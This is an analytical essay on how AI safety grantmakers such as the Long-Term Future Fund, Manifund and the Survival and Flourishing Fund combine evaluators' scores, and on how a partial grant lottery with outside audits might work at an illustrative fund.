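The other managers did not have to score, and if none of them did, a 3 from the lead evaluator was enough. This may have happened often. The fund's outgoing chair wrote in 2023 that, by default, only one fund manager looked at most applications, with the chair as a second reviewer. Most managers had other jobs and worked three to ten hours a week for the fund. In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263.

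When several managers did score, it was easier for one of them to stop a grant than to make one. If one manager gives a score of $s$, the average of the others' scores must be above

$$\frac{mT - s}{m - 1}$$

With a threshold of 2.9, this gives the following requirements.

| Managers scoring | Others' average needed if one gives +5 | If one gives 0 | If one gives −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | Impossible | Impossible |
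| 3 | 1.85 | 4.35 | Impossible |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.9 | Impossible |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

When two managers score an application, a 5 from one is enough if the other gives it at least a 1. If either gives it a 0, the application fails whatever the other's score. A −5 blocks a grant unless at least four other people give it nearly full marks. Under the old threshold of 2.0, an application scored 5 and 0 would have passed with an average of 2.5. When the fund raised the threshold because money was short, it also gave each sceptic more power, probably without meaning to.

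The scores were not precise enough to rank the best applications. The fund says its managers mostly tried to judge how likely a grant was to reach the threshold, and scored less carefully when the answer was obvious. A grant averaging 4.5 was therefore not reliably better than one averaging 3.8.

Some of the fund's managers plan to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, which uses almost the same rule. ARM Fund's undated *Our grantmaking process* gives a threshold "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". According to the same document, other managers read the lead evaluator's assessment before they score. This saves time, but it means the scores are not independent. Other reviewers then check legal and similar matters, and almost all approved applications pass.

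The Long-Term Future Fund's managers did not make the final decision on grants either. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* says that CEA would review their recommendations internally. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a manager writes that he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to fit CEA's operational constraints. Grants to individuals and companies, and those close to policy or advocacy, took disproportionate time and created legal or reputational risk. He thinks this tradeoff was reasonable for CEA, but he did not want to keep making it.

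### How close the borderline cases were

For the 2023 post, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, ranked six months of applications by average score and calculated the cost of funding every application above each possible threshold. A threshold of 2.5 would have cost about $5 million, and a threshold of 2.0 about $7.5 million. Applications averaging between 2.0 and 2.5 therefore accounted for roughly $2.5 million, a third of the total at the lower threshold.

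If two managers score an application, a one-point drop in one manager's score lowers the average by half a point. At the lower bar, a third of the money would therefore have gone to applications that one manager could have blocked by scoring them one point lower. This figure is rough because the fund rounded its budgets and did not say how many managers scored each application. The more managers scored an application, the less one manager's point would have counted.

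Parikh and another manager, Linch Zhang, then picked grants at random from each level of the ranking and blended them into fictional examples. In one, a recent master's graduate would get a $75,000 stipend to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher, but only if the fund raised about $5 million. A lower-ranked example was $85,000 for a computer scientist to move into agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, after an earlier grant had produced no substantial results. The fund warns that the ranking probably does not represent any individual manager's views very well.

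Zhang also describes a common type of application near the funding bar. A promising student or recent graduate wants six to twelve months' pay for a project that excites a fairly prominent mentor but not the fund's managers. He thinks the median application of this type would have been just above the bar before November 2022 and a bit below it afterwards. Whether such a student got a grant could therefore depend on when they applied and on whether the mentor or a manager judged the project.

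In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised cases that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They include:

- $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of an interpretability tool with readable Python programs
- $25,000 for an expert in international law to finish a book on governing catastrophic AI risks
- $50,000 for a group that builds an AI safety community in Southeast Asia
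- $65,000 for three people to develop a test of how strongly language models pursue goals
- $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting the behaviour of AI systems

The post does not reveal which ones were funded. One reader complained about this and wondered whether the fund had rejected them all, since the post also describes them as "at or just below" the threshold. An outsider could not tell from the descriptions which ones to fund, although the managers knew far more about the real applicants. The cases are also so different that comparing them involves deciding how much a law book matters relative to a benchmark, and competent people's tastes are likely to differ on that.

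### The fund's successor

EA Funds has started a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million from the old fund's balance. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time, and at launch it was still hiring a second grantmaker. EA Funds promises quarterly reports explaining representative grants, but it gave no scoring rule in its launch announcement. Until the team grows, grant decisions will presumably depend heavily on Lundin's judgment.

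The old fund's managers expected the change of staff to matter. They chose not to pass on the name because, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". This is only their opinion, but they had seen thousands of applications, and they came close to admitting that different managers would have built a different portfolio. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, has arranged to evaluate the new fund, so donors will get some outside information.

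### Funders where one supporter can be enough

Manifund, a funding platform, is the clearest case of one person being able to make a grant. It gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who choose projects themselves. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth about $2 million between April 2025 and June 2026, and names the regrantor for each. Of the 20 projects that received the most money, eight were funded by only one regrantor. The largest of these, an AI safety research group in Sydney, received $150,000 from Joel Becker. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, mentions approving one project before contributing to it, so there seems to be a final check, but a regrantor does not need to convince a committee.

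Fourteen regrantors gave money in this period, but two of them, Becker and Neel Nanda, provided about 40% of it. Some of the published reasons are openly personal. Becker supported a group that makes public demonstrations of AI systems partly because its tests "in the wild" appealed to him given his own work. Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, and begins his explanation with "I asked Forethought to apply". But one regrantor cannot stop another from funding a project, so an idea that 13 of the 14 dislike might still get money.

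The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines individual opinions through its S-Process. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names most of the 12 evaluators who advised Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in that year's round. Evaluators enter their opinions into software that simulates how the money would be divided, then discuss and revise them. The funder decides how far to defer to each evaluator. In an earlier round, according to the fund, funders could also adjust the final amounts.

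Suppose a funder using the S-Process has $10 million and defers 60% to one evaluator and 20% to each of two others. A project that only one of the 20% evaluators likes could still receive up to about $2 million. If three managers at the Long-Term Future Fund had scored the same project 5, 0 and 0, its average would have been 1.7 and it would have been rejected. A project with one strong supporter therefore has a better chance in the S-Process, where no evaluator has a veto.

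In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the funder has much more power than any evaluator. Jaan Tallinn is the only named funder, and he also sets the priorities. The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Only applicants who first win a "Speculation Grant" are guaranteed consideration, so the main evaluators may never see some applications.

Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, started the platform Lightcone Commons in 2026. It uses the S-Process with several funders at once, including Tallinn, the ARM Fund and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supports Coefficient Giving. The first round is expected to distribute about $20 million, including some of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining balance. According to *Lightcone Commons*, funders keep full control of their money and evaluators receive 2% of the amounts they recommend. Evaluators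 therefore earn more when funders defer to them more, which could reward them for good judgment or for agreeing with funders.

This arrangement could make the opinions of a few evaluators matter more across the field. Previously, an applicant rejected by one funder could hope that another funder's staff would disagree. If several funders defer to the same evaluators, the applicant loses that second opinion. This isn't inevitable, because funders can follow different evaluators and, as *Introducing Lightcone Commons* explains, bring their own.

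The $1 million round at grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects, had three reviewers and one funder, Anton Makiievskyi. Grants ran from $5,000 to $50,000, and decisions were due by 28 July 2026. All three reviewers are also Manifund regrantors. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists "critiques, critiques of critiques, evals, sensemaking, and weird maybe-cool ideas" as what one of them, Gavin Leech, was looking for, so applicants can learn his preferences before applying. The organisers do not explain how they combine the three opinions, so it is unclear whether one reviewer could approve or block a grant alone.

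*We're building grantmaking.ai* promised to publish all applications, reviews and decisions, which would make this round easier to study than the others. But the reviewers could see one another's opinions. When a reader warned that reviewers might follow the first few comments or well-known names, the organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviews and scores but decided against it for this round.

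| Funder | Can one evaluator make a grant? | Can one evaluator stop a grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | No, senior staff must approve it | Often, by not recommending it |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Yes, if nobody else scores it, subject to CEA's review | Yes, in most cases |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Only if the funder defers to her | No, but the funder can |
| Manifund's regrantors | Yes, within her budget | No |
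| grantmaking.ai | Not stated | Not stated |

### Disagreement and the missing rubrics

A manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund that supports effective altruism projects, wrote that large disagreements within its committee were not uncommon, even among people who shared the same broad principles. He compared grant decisions to hiring or picking start-ups, where he thinks some variation between decision-makers is unavoidable. He doubted that more discussion was worth the time, though some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had told him that it helped them.

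According to a note in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 post, if money had been very tight, some managers and advisers would have opposed every biosecurity grant, while others would still have funded a $4,000 visit to a biosecurity organisation. This disagreement reflects lasting preferences rather than day-to-day variation.

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group argued that the major AI safety funders judge most governance applications informally, without written rubrics that assign points to stated criteria and specify what an applicant must do to earn them. The critic also argued that funders favour research over advocacy because their staff do. By the critic's count, US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and the grantmaking teams had about four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate.

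The critic had an interest in the matter, since several of these funders had turned down the critic's group and it had run out of money. Still, the critic sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders before publishing, and reports that none of their corrections affected the main claim. The Long-Term Future Fund's own examples from 2023 are also mostly for research and training, and none is for direct political advocacy.

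Some grantmakers replied while the critic was preparing the article:

- One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that no well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and that his fund deliberately employed people with different principles.
- Another thought that it was too difficult to estimate cost-effectiveness correctly, so grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses.
- A third grantmaker feared that applicants would game explicit targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

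Many public funders publish scoring criteria, and so did an earlier scheme within effective altruism. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* describes how staff immediately rejected 413 of 722 applications, then scored the rest with a weighted rubric covering track record, values and plans. They interviewed 63 applicants for grants from a £500,000 budget and discussed those they disagreed about most. Coefficient Giving also publishes criteria for AI governance grants, including track record and strategic judgment, but evaluates applications "holistically", without fixed weights.

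The charge of bias towards research is harder to assess, because legal and tax rules might lead funders to support less advocacy even if their staff favoured it. Coefficient Giving told the critic that it had a particularly high bar for groups that lobby, partly because donations to them receive less favourable tax treatment. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* also mentions that grants close to advocacy are legally difficult. Testing for bias would require comparing the success rates of research and advocacy proposals that are of similar quality and face similar legal obstacles.

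A rubric would make a grantmaker's preferences easier to see. When she gives an application a single score of 2, nobody can tell whether she found the plan weak or the topic dull. Separate scores for the plan, the team and the topic would show which. But someone has to decide how many points the topic is worth, and that person's taste would affect every application.

### No repeat reviews and no draws

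No published study appears to have had two independent groups evaluate the same AI safety grant applications. The disagreement that managers describe is believable, because reviewers often disagree elsewhere, but nobody has measured how many AI safety grants this disagreement changes.

As the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it sent almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons, with applicants' permission, while continuing to consider the pending ones itself. Some proposals will therefore get two decisions, and comparing these would be an easy way to see how often evaluators agree. The results could overstate agreement, though, because some of the fund's managers take part in both decisions. A funder could test this more reliably by sending 50 applications to two lead evaluators who don't see each other's scores.

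There is also no sign that any AI safety funder has used or publicly proposed a partial lottery. The critic who objected to the lack of rubrics came close to the usual argument for a lottery, writing that if grantmakers can't estimate the value of projects even to the nearest factor of ten, they can't usefully pick between them. But the critic proposed prioritizing every plausible grant in the most effective category, which the critic considers to be advocacy.

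Effective altruists have a different kind of lottery, the donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a draw decides which of them will choose where all of it goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. If ten people contribute $10,000 each, each has a 10% chance of directing $100,000, so on average each still directs $10,000. The attraction is that the winner directs enough money to make careful research worthwhile, and the other nine can skip it.

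A draw among proposals reduces the influence of one person's preferences, but a donor lottery increases it, because the winner decides where all of that year's money goes. Suppose one of the ten donors wants to fund theory and the rest want experiments. If they give separately, theory gets $10,000. In a donor lottery, theory has a 10% chance of getting the whole $100,000 and a 90% chance of getting nothing, so the average is the same.

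## What a draw at an AI safety fund would look like, and the objections to it

A research fellow at CEA spent about 90 hours on whether effective altruist funders should choose some grants at random, and was still unsure afterwards. The fellow found that published models rarely compare lotteries with the best available alternative and offer no easy way to predict how well a lottery would work at a particular fund. A worked example can make the choices and their drawbacks easier to judge.

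The fund in this example is invented. It makes small grants for AI safety work, receives 100 applications a round and can pay for 20. The average grant is $30,000, so each round pays out $600,000. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* describes a similar real round that has no draw.

### Rules for a fund with 20 grants

This fund's draw covers new projects that need at most $50,000 and are run by individuals or small teams. Renewals, the running costs of existing organisations and projects that a grantmaker invited go through ordinary review and are funded from a separate budget. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), advice from a coalition that wants to reform research assessment, recommends starting with small calls and small projects so that applicants and evaluators can get used to the idea. Each person may submit only one application per round.

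Three evaluators score every application without seeing one another's scores. They also vote on whether the project is sound, and it needs two yes votes to qualify. The fund pays for the ten sound proposals with the highest average scores, then picks ten more by lottery from the next 30. Its board sets these numbers before anyone reads an application, so an evaluator can't improve her favourites' odds by asking for a smaller pool. If there are too few sound proposals to fill the pool, the fund publishes the shortfall.

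At $300 per review, the two extra evaluators cost as much as two grants, but under the earlier model's assumptions, better scores make up for this. The draw then reduces the value of the 20 grants by about 4%. With three scores averaged and no draw, an evaluator who favours a proposal by a tenth of a standard deviation raises its chance of funding by 1.3 percentage points. The draw lowers this to 1.1 points. For a fund like this, what it could learn from a draw is a better reason to hold one than this small reduction in an evaluator's influence.

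Some projects should not enter the draw even if they are well designed, because they could do harm. Suppose each of three evaluators independently notices 70% of harmful projects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one flag were enough to reject a project, the fund would reject 97% of the harmful projects but also 14% of the harmless ones. Requiring two flags would reduce the wrongful rejections to under 1%, but 22% of the harmful projects would get through. The fund therefore lets any evaluator pause a project by describing a specific harm in writing. Someone who did not score the project then investigates and decides.

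To run the draw, the fund numbers the 30 applications and sends the list to an outsider. It announces in advance which public random number it will use, such as the result of a national lottery on a particular date, and publishes the short program that uses this number to order the applications. CoARA recommends publishing the procedure to build trust. Researchers running clinical trials also have to prove that nobody interfered with the randomisation, and *Rapid, easy, and cheap randomization* describes an inexpensive way for a third party to do it.

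The fund pays for the first ten projects in the order and keeps the rest as a waiting list in case a winner drops out. When ACX Grants, a small-grants programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, announced its 2025 results, 40 of its 42 grantees had confirmed that they still wanted the money.

A fair draw can still produce a lopsided result. If the pool contains 15 theoretical and 15 experimental proposals, at least eight of the ten winners will be of the same kind in about one round in 20. The board could prevent this by drawing five of each, but it would have to define the categories and decide how many grants each should get. Those decisions would bring back some of the influence the draw was meant to limit.

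The fund tells applicants whether they lost at review or in the draw. Stafford and colleagues say any trial of a lottery has to decide beforehand whether to disclose this. Golberg (2022), in *Arma 2022*, suspects that knowing funding is literally a lottery will be much more demoralising than thinking it is effectively one. He also asks whether a university will treat two researchers equally in a promotion if both cleared the threshold but only one won. The fund can help a little by giving each loser a letter saying that evaluators judged the project sound and that it had a one-in-three chance in the draw but lost. Other funders and employers could take that into account. The public list of grants does not separate the drawn ones from the rest, so that it doesn't mark some winners as merely lucky.

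Letting losers re-enter automatically would not raise their overall chance of a grant, because it adds no money. If every loser could enter the next draw once, alongside 30 new proposals, the chance of winning each draw would settle at about 18%. Two attempts would then give the same one-in-three chance as a single draw without re-entry, but many winners would wait longer. The fund therefore lets people apply again with an updated proposal but does not reserve places for them.

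### If a few projects are worth more than all the rest

AI safety funders often believe most of their impact comes from a few projects. Austin Chen of Manifund argued this in a comment on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), a post by a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. Chen compared AI safety funding to early investment in start-ups, where missing the next Facebook is worse than backing 99 failures. On this view, a draw among good proposals is reckless because it could reject one of those few projects.

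How reckless it is depends on whether evaluators can recognise the best project in advance. If the average of three evaluators' scores has a correlation of 0.41 with a project's later worth, as in the earlier model, the best of the 100 projects has these chances of a grant:

| Procedure | Chance that the best project gets a grant |
|---|---|
| One grantmaker, strict ranking | 46% |
| Three evaluators, strict ranking | 58% |
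| Three evaluators, ten outright awards and ten by draw | 53% |
| Three evaluators, all 20 awards by draw from the top 60 | 31% |

Holding a draw lowers the illustrative fund's chance of funding the best project by five percentage points, which is a real loss if that project matters more than the other 99. But the fund is still more likely to choose the best project than a lone grantmaker who ranks everything. This objection is much stronger against a threshold lottery.

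Chen also thinks the best projects often don't look especially good at the start. His own company, Manifold, was turned down by the start-up programme Y Combinator but won an ACX grant. If he is right, evaluators will give some of the best projects middling scores, and a strict ranking will miss them too. The draw at least gives such a project a one-in-three chance if it reaches the pool. But one successful company is very weak evidence about how often this happens.

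### Projects that could do harm

Jeff Kaufman replied to Chen that a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can make things worse. It might fund someone who argues for AI safety so badly that listeners turn against it, or someone who is careless with dangerous information.

Chen answered with two invented sets of 100 projects, most of them worth about nothing. In the first set, one project is worth +1,000 and four are worth −100 each, so a project chosen at random is worth +6 on average. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so the average is −10 and a random draw would do more harm than good on average. If a screen removed two of the three harmful projects and no good ones, the average would rise to about +10. Chen believes that reality is closer to his first set, but nobody has measured this.

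A fund that is unsure should therefore screen for harm before the draw. But grantmakers can easily use a vague concern about harm to reject work they dislike. Linch describes having minor worries about an applicant's history and starting to investigate, then finding that another grantmaker had already paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. Requiring a written, specific reason for each concern would not have prevented his initial worry, but it would let the fund count, after a few years, how many of its warnings were justified.

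### Proposals that other funders have turned down

A new fund attracts applicants whom older funds have rejected, sometimes for good reasons that the new fund does not know. Many of the rejected projects that Linch describes later got money from someone else. In one case, an academic proposed what the application called a new line of research. None of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers knew the area, so Linch asked around until he found a scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the work was routine there. In other cases, donors funded projects because they were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would have funded them, although it had already rejected some of them.

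A draw makes this problem worse if it replaces the phone calls that a careful grantmaker would make about a borderline proposal. The illustrative fund can avoid this by sending other funders a single list of the 40 proposals that might receive money and asking for warnings before it holds the draw. Chen suggests a similar batch check for funders that work in rounds, because separate requests interrupt other grantmakers too often. By August 2023, Manifund had consulted other funders on only two of its roughly 20 grants.

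Deciding how the fund should use the answers is harder. If it dropped every proposal that another fund had rejected, the taste of one grantmaker at the other fund would decide the outcome at both. Linch warns that well-coordinated grantmakers may make the same mistakes. Linch also says that most rejections happen because the expected results don't justify the cost, which is a judgment about value on which another fund may reasonably differ.

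Linch would share with the next funder findings about an applicant's character and judgments of earlier work that the funder can't see for itself, but not the fact that a proposal fell below his own fund's bar. One commenter objected that even this limited sharing lets damaging opinions circulate in private, where the applicant can't answer them. The illustrative fund could reduce that risk by telling an applicant about any serious allegation and asking for a response, unless doing so would expose the person who made it.

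### More applications, fewer renewals and urgent work

After the British Academy introduced its draw, applications rose by about 70%. With the same rise, the illustrative fund would receive 170 applications and need 210 more reviews, costing $63,000. If the extra applications were all weak, few would reach the draw and other applicants' odds would hardly change, but the fund would still spend the equivalent of two grants on reviewing them. It could save most of that money by having two people skim each application before full scoring and dropping those that both reject.

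Skimming screens out weak applications only if they look weak. In the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, the share of proposals below the 70% quality threshold fell from about 20% to about 5% as applicants began to use language models. Some proposals may have improved, but reviewers can now infer less from polished writing about the work behind it. A short sample of earlier work, or a ten-minute call before the draw, might be a better test than a longer form.

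A draw would also be a problem for anyone who needs steady support. In a comment on *Lotteries for everything?*, Gavin Taylor argued that a researcher who makes an interesting discovery with a random grant should not have to wait several years to win another draw before following it up. He suggested using random awards for early-career researchers and pilot projects. An organisation that had to win a one-in-three draw every year would have about a 4% chance of winning three years in a row, and its staff would understandably look for other jobs.

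That is why the illustrative fund leaves renewals and running costs out of the draw. But a grantmaker then decides which of the drawn projects continue, so her preferences could affect funding again a year later. The fund can limit this by asking evaluators who did not score the original proposal to judge the renewal, without telling them whether the project was first funded by draw.

The draw takes minutes, so the delay for urgent work comes from waiting for a round to close. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates that its grant rounds take six to eight months, while most organisations that win one of its Speculation Grants receive the money within a month of approval. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a small-grants round that has speed as its first priority and aims for decisions in weeks.

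A fund could also randomise without rounds. It would set score cutoffs from earlier applications, pay for each very high-scoring proposal as it arrived and give each middle-scoring proposal an immediate one-in-three chance of funding. On average, ten of 30 middle-scoring proposals would still be funded, but the number would typically vary by two or three either way, so the fund would need a reserve of about $80,000. A fund that did use rounds might keep one or two places in each for emergencies, with a named person responsible for each exception.

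A draw is of little use if there is enough money for every sound proposal. One reply to a reader of the grantmaking.ai announcement suggested that there was already more funding than great applicants. If so, whoever judges which proposals are sound also decides which get funded, and the fund should spend its effort on that judgment. A draw could still help a fund that cannot fully evaluate every promising application. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the programme received 654 applications and passed over some great ideas because nobody could evaluate them deeply enough. Such a fund could draw lots to choose which promising applications get a full evaluation, and its grantmakers would then decide only among those.

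### Large grants, invited projects and the choice of fields

The illustrative fund awards about $300,000 by draw in each round. With two rounds a year, that would be 0.06% of the $1 billion that Hazell expects AI safety grantmakers to direct in 2026. Even if the grantmaking.ai round reached its goal of about $1 million a month and awarded all of it by lot, that would be only a little over 1% of the $1 billion.

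Large grants are hard to include in a draw. A funder deciding whether to give $10 million to an established research organisation usually has no pool of equally good rivals, and ending 50 jobs on a coin toss would badly hurt people who did nothing wrong. The established funders also do much of their work through their own contacts. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes them as especially suited to larger grants, repeat grantees and opportunities already in their networks.

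FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, runs an invitation-only grant programme with $12 million from Coefficient Giving. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. A lottery among the nominees would be easy to run, but it would not help a researcher whom none of the experts knows.

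A funder chooses which fields to support before any draw takes place, and the draw can't correct that choice. If a dominant funder doubts that mathematical theory is useful, few theorists will apply, and some people will leave the field or never enter it. The funder could counteract its preferences by reserving part of its budget for an open call on any topic and having different people judge whether the proposals are sound, though it would still decide how much to reserve.

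### Other ways to limit one person's taste

Several other checks address the same problem, and most are easier to explain to applicants than a draw. We can compare them using the earlier case, in which one grantmaker scores theoretical proposals half a standard deviation too high and her colleagues have no bias for or against theory. A fair result would give theory 10 of the 20 grants.

| Procedure | Grants to theory, out of 20 |
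|---|---|
| She ranks all proposals alone | 13.4 |
| She ranks alone, with ten outright awards and ten by draw | 13.0 |
| She and a colleague each award ten grants | 12.1 |
| Three evaluators score every proposal | 11.6 |
| Three evaluators, with ten outright awards and ten by draw | 11.4 |
| Three evaluators each score a random third of the proposals | 11.3 |

Random assignment limits her effect on the field slightly more than having three people score everything, because she never sees two thirds of the theoretical proposals. It also needs only a third as many reviews. But each applicant's result still depends on one person, and the fund doesn't get the added accuracy of averaging several scores. It also can't match proposals with reviewers who know the subject.

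Assigning proposals to evaluators at random makes the evaluators' habits visible. If three evaluators receive comparable proposals round after round, a lasting difference in how often they approve theoretical work probably comes from the evaluators. When a fund assigns all the theoretical proposals to its theorist, nobody can tell whether she is generous or the proposals were unusually good that year. An evaluator in an earlier round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that Jaan Tallinn partly randomises the choice of evaluators, which prevents the same few people from deciding every round. The fund also tells applicants that a different round will likely have different evaluators with different opinions.

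Separate budgets work best when the people holding them disagree. If the second person in the table favoured experiments as strongly as the first favours theory, each kind would again receive ten grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) describes a version of separate budgets. Since 2024 the fund has had separate evaluators for projects that promote freedom and for projects that promote fairness. In 2026 each of these two tracks has three evaluators and $2 million to $4 million, while the main track has six evaluators and $10 million to $20 million. But Tallinn pays for all three, so although the tracks let different evaluators influence the grants, the evaluators are not independent of him.

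More separate budgets also mean more people who can fund a harmful project alone. If each of three budget holders would independently approve it 10% of the time, the chance that at least one approves it is 27%. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the most mistaken member ends up making the decision. Manifund's regrantors and any similar group therefore need a shared check for harm, even if they otherwise decide separately.

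A written rubric would make her preference easier to see, but would not by itself change the first line of the table, because she could give theory the same extra points under a heading such as "importance". Rubrics are most useful for the soundness vote, where the questions can be narrow. Asking whether a plan could be completed with the requested money leaves less room for taste than asking whether the topic matters.

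The last check is an outside audit of rejections. Each round, the fund would send an auditor 15 randomly chosen rejected proposals mixed with 15 that passed, without revealing which were which. If 20% of the fund's rejections were wrong, the sample would contain at least one mistake 96% of the time. If 5% were wrong, it would contain one only about half the time, so a clean result in one round would prove little. The auditor will also have personal tastes, so they should come from outside the fund's usual circle.

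Giving What We Can (2023) is the nearest precedent in this field. It evaluated the Emerging Challenges Fund of Longview Philanthropy, a group that advises large donors, and received private documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. It then recommended the fund and planned to give it half the budget of Giving What We Can's own Risks and Resilience Fund. This shows that a funder will sometimes share confidential files with an outsider. An audit of rejections would need the same access to files on rejected applicants, and Linch's reasons for keeping rejections private would not rule out an audit if the auditor also kept them private.

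An audit comes too late to help applicants in the current round, but it can cover large grants, which a draw can't. At $300 per review, reviewing 30 proposals costs $9,000, less than a third of one average grant. If everyone involved shares the grantmaker's preference, only the draw offsets that preference, and only slightly when ten grants are awarded outright.

### What the fund could learn from its winners and losers

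Each round of the illustrative draw produces 10 winners and 20 losers, separated only by chance. If the fund follows both groups, it can estimate what its grants achieve from any lasting difference between them. Ordinary funding doesn't allow as clean a comparison, because winners and losers usually differed before the grant.

Thirty people are too few for an answer. The number of winners needed is

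$$n_W = \left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right)\frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.8})^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $r$ is the number of losers per winner and $\delta$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The two values $z_{0.975} = 1.96$ and $z_{0.8} = 0.84$ correspond to the usual 5% significance level and to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For an effect of half a standard deviation and two losers per winner,

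$$n_W = 1.5 \times \frac{7.85}{0.25} \approx 47$$

so the fund needs about 47 winners and 94 losers, or five rounds. With two rounds a year and an 18-month wait for results, it would have an answer after about four years.

Half a standard deviation is a large effect. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the fund would need about 294 winners, or 30 rounds. It would also need more rounds if some losers found money elsewhere. If a third of the losers carried out the same project with another funder's money, a true effect of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.33 in the comparison, and the fund would need 11 rounds instead of five. It should still count those people as losers, because leaving them out would make the two groups no longer comparable.

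The fund also has to choose its measure of success before the first draw. Publications would be a poor measure for someone who used a grant to learn a skill or organise a community. The fund could pay every applicant in the draw a small sum for a report 18 months later and have outside researchers rate the reports without knowing who won. The ratings would again depend on individual preferences, so several people should rate each report.

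A large difference between winners and losers would show that the money helped, but not that the grantmakers had chosen well. A grant might let almost anyone in the pool leave a part-time job and do much more research, even if the evaluators' scores were useless. Conversely, evaluators might correctly identify the most able people, who would then succeed with or without the grant.

To test whether its scores predict results, the fund has to compare people who received the same treatment. It could compare outright winners with drawn winners, since both groups received money but the first scored higher. If scores predict results as well as the earlier model assumes, this would take about 72 people in each group, or eight rounds. Comparing drawn winners only with each other would take about 470 of them, because their scores are so close together. Comparing outright winners with drawn winners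 also has a weakness, since a proposal with a top score may ask for more money or attract other donors.

A third question, and the most expensive to answer, is whether a draw chooses better projects than a grantmaker. Stafford and colleagues worked out what a trial would require at a large British health research programme. The trial would randomly assign sound proposals to a lottery or a committee, then compare the patient benefit from the projects each one funded. To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power, each method would have to fund 132 projects. At a 20% success rate, that would require 1,320 applications in total.

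Stafford and colleagues estimate that a funder with four panels would need 7.3 years to make the awards, and that final results would arrive around year 17 at the earliest. The trial might add only about £1 million to the funder's costs, because the funder would have spent the grant money anyway. The illustrative fund makes 20 awards a round, so it would need 14 rounds to make enough of them, even if all 20 counted toward the trial. By the time it had results, the research topics and probably the evaluators would have changed.

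A larger pool would make an effect easier to detect. The UK government's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If it had funded 20 of the shortlisted projects outright and drawn 40 by lot from the other 81, two similar rounds would have been enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation from its grants. But all 81 would have had to be sound, and the institute would have had to accept losing some projects its reviewers strongly preferred. Several small funds could reach similar numbers by using the same rules and measures and pooling their results.

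Funds can answer some questions without awarding grants by lot. Stafford and colleagues suggest shadow experiments, in which a funder makes its usual decisions and compares them with the full range of results that a draw could have produced. Suppose 12 of 30 sound proposals are theoretical, and a grantmaker chooses ten proposals, eight of them theoretical. A draw would choose four theoretical proposals on average, and eight or more only about 0.3% of the time, so chance can't plausibly explain her lean towards theory. It might reflect her taste or a year of unusually good theoretical proposals. The fund could find out more by asking a second grantmaker to choose ten from the same 30 without seeing the first list.
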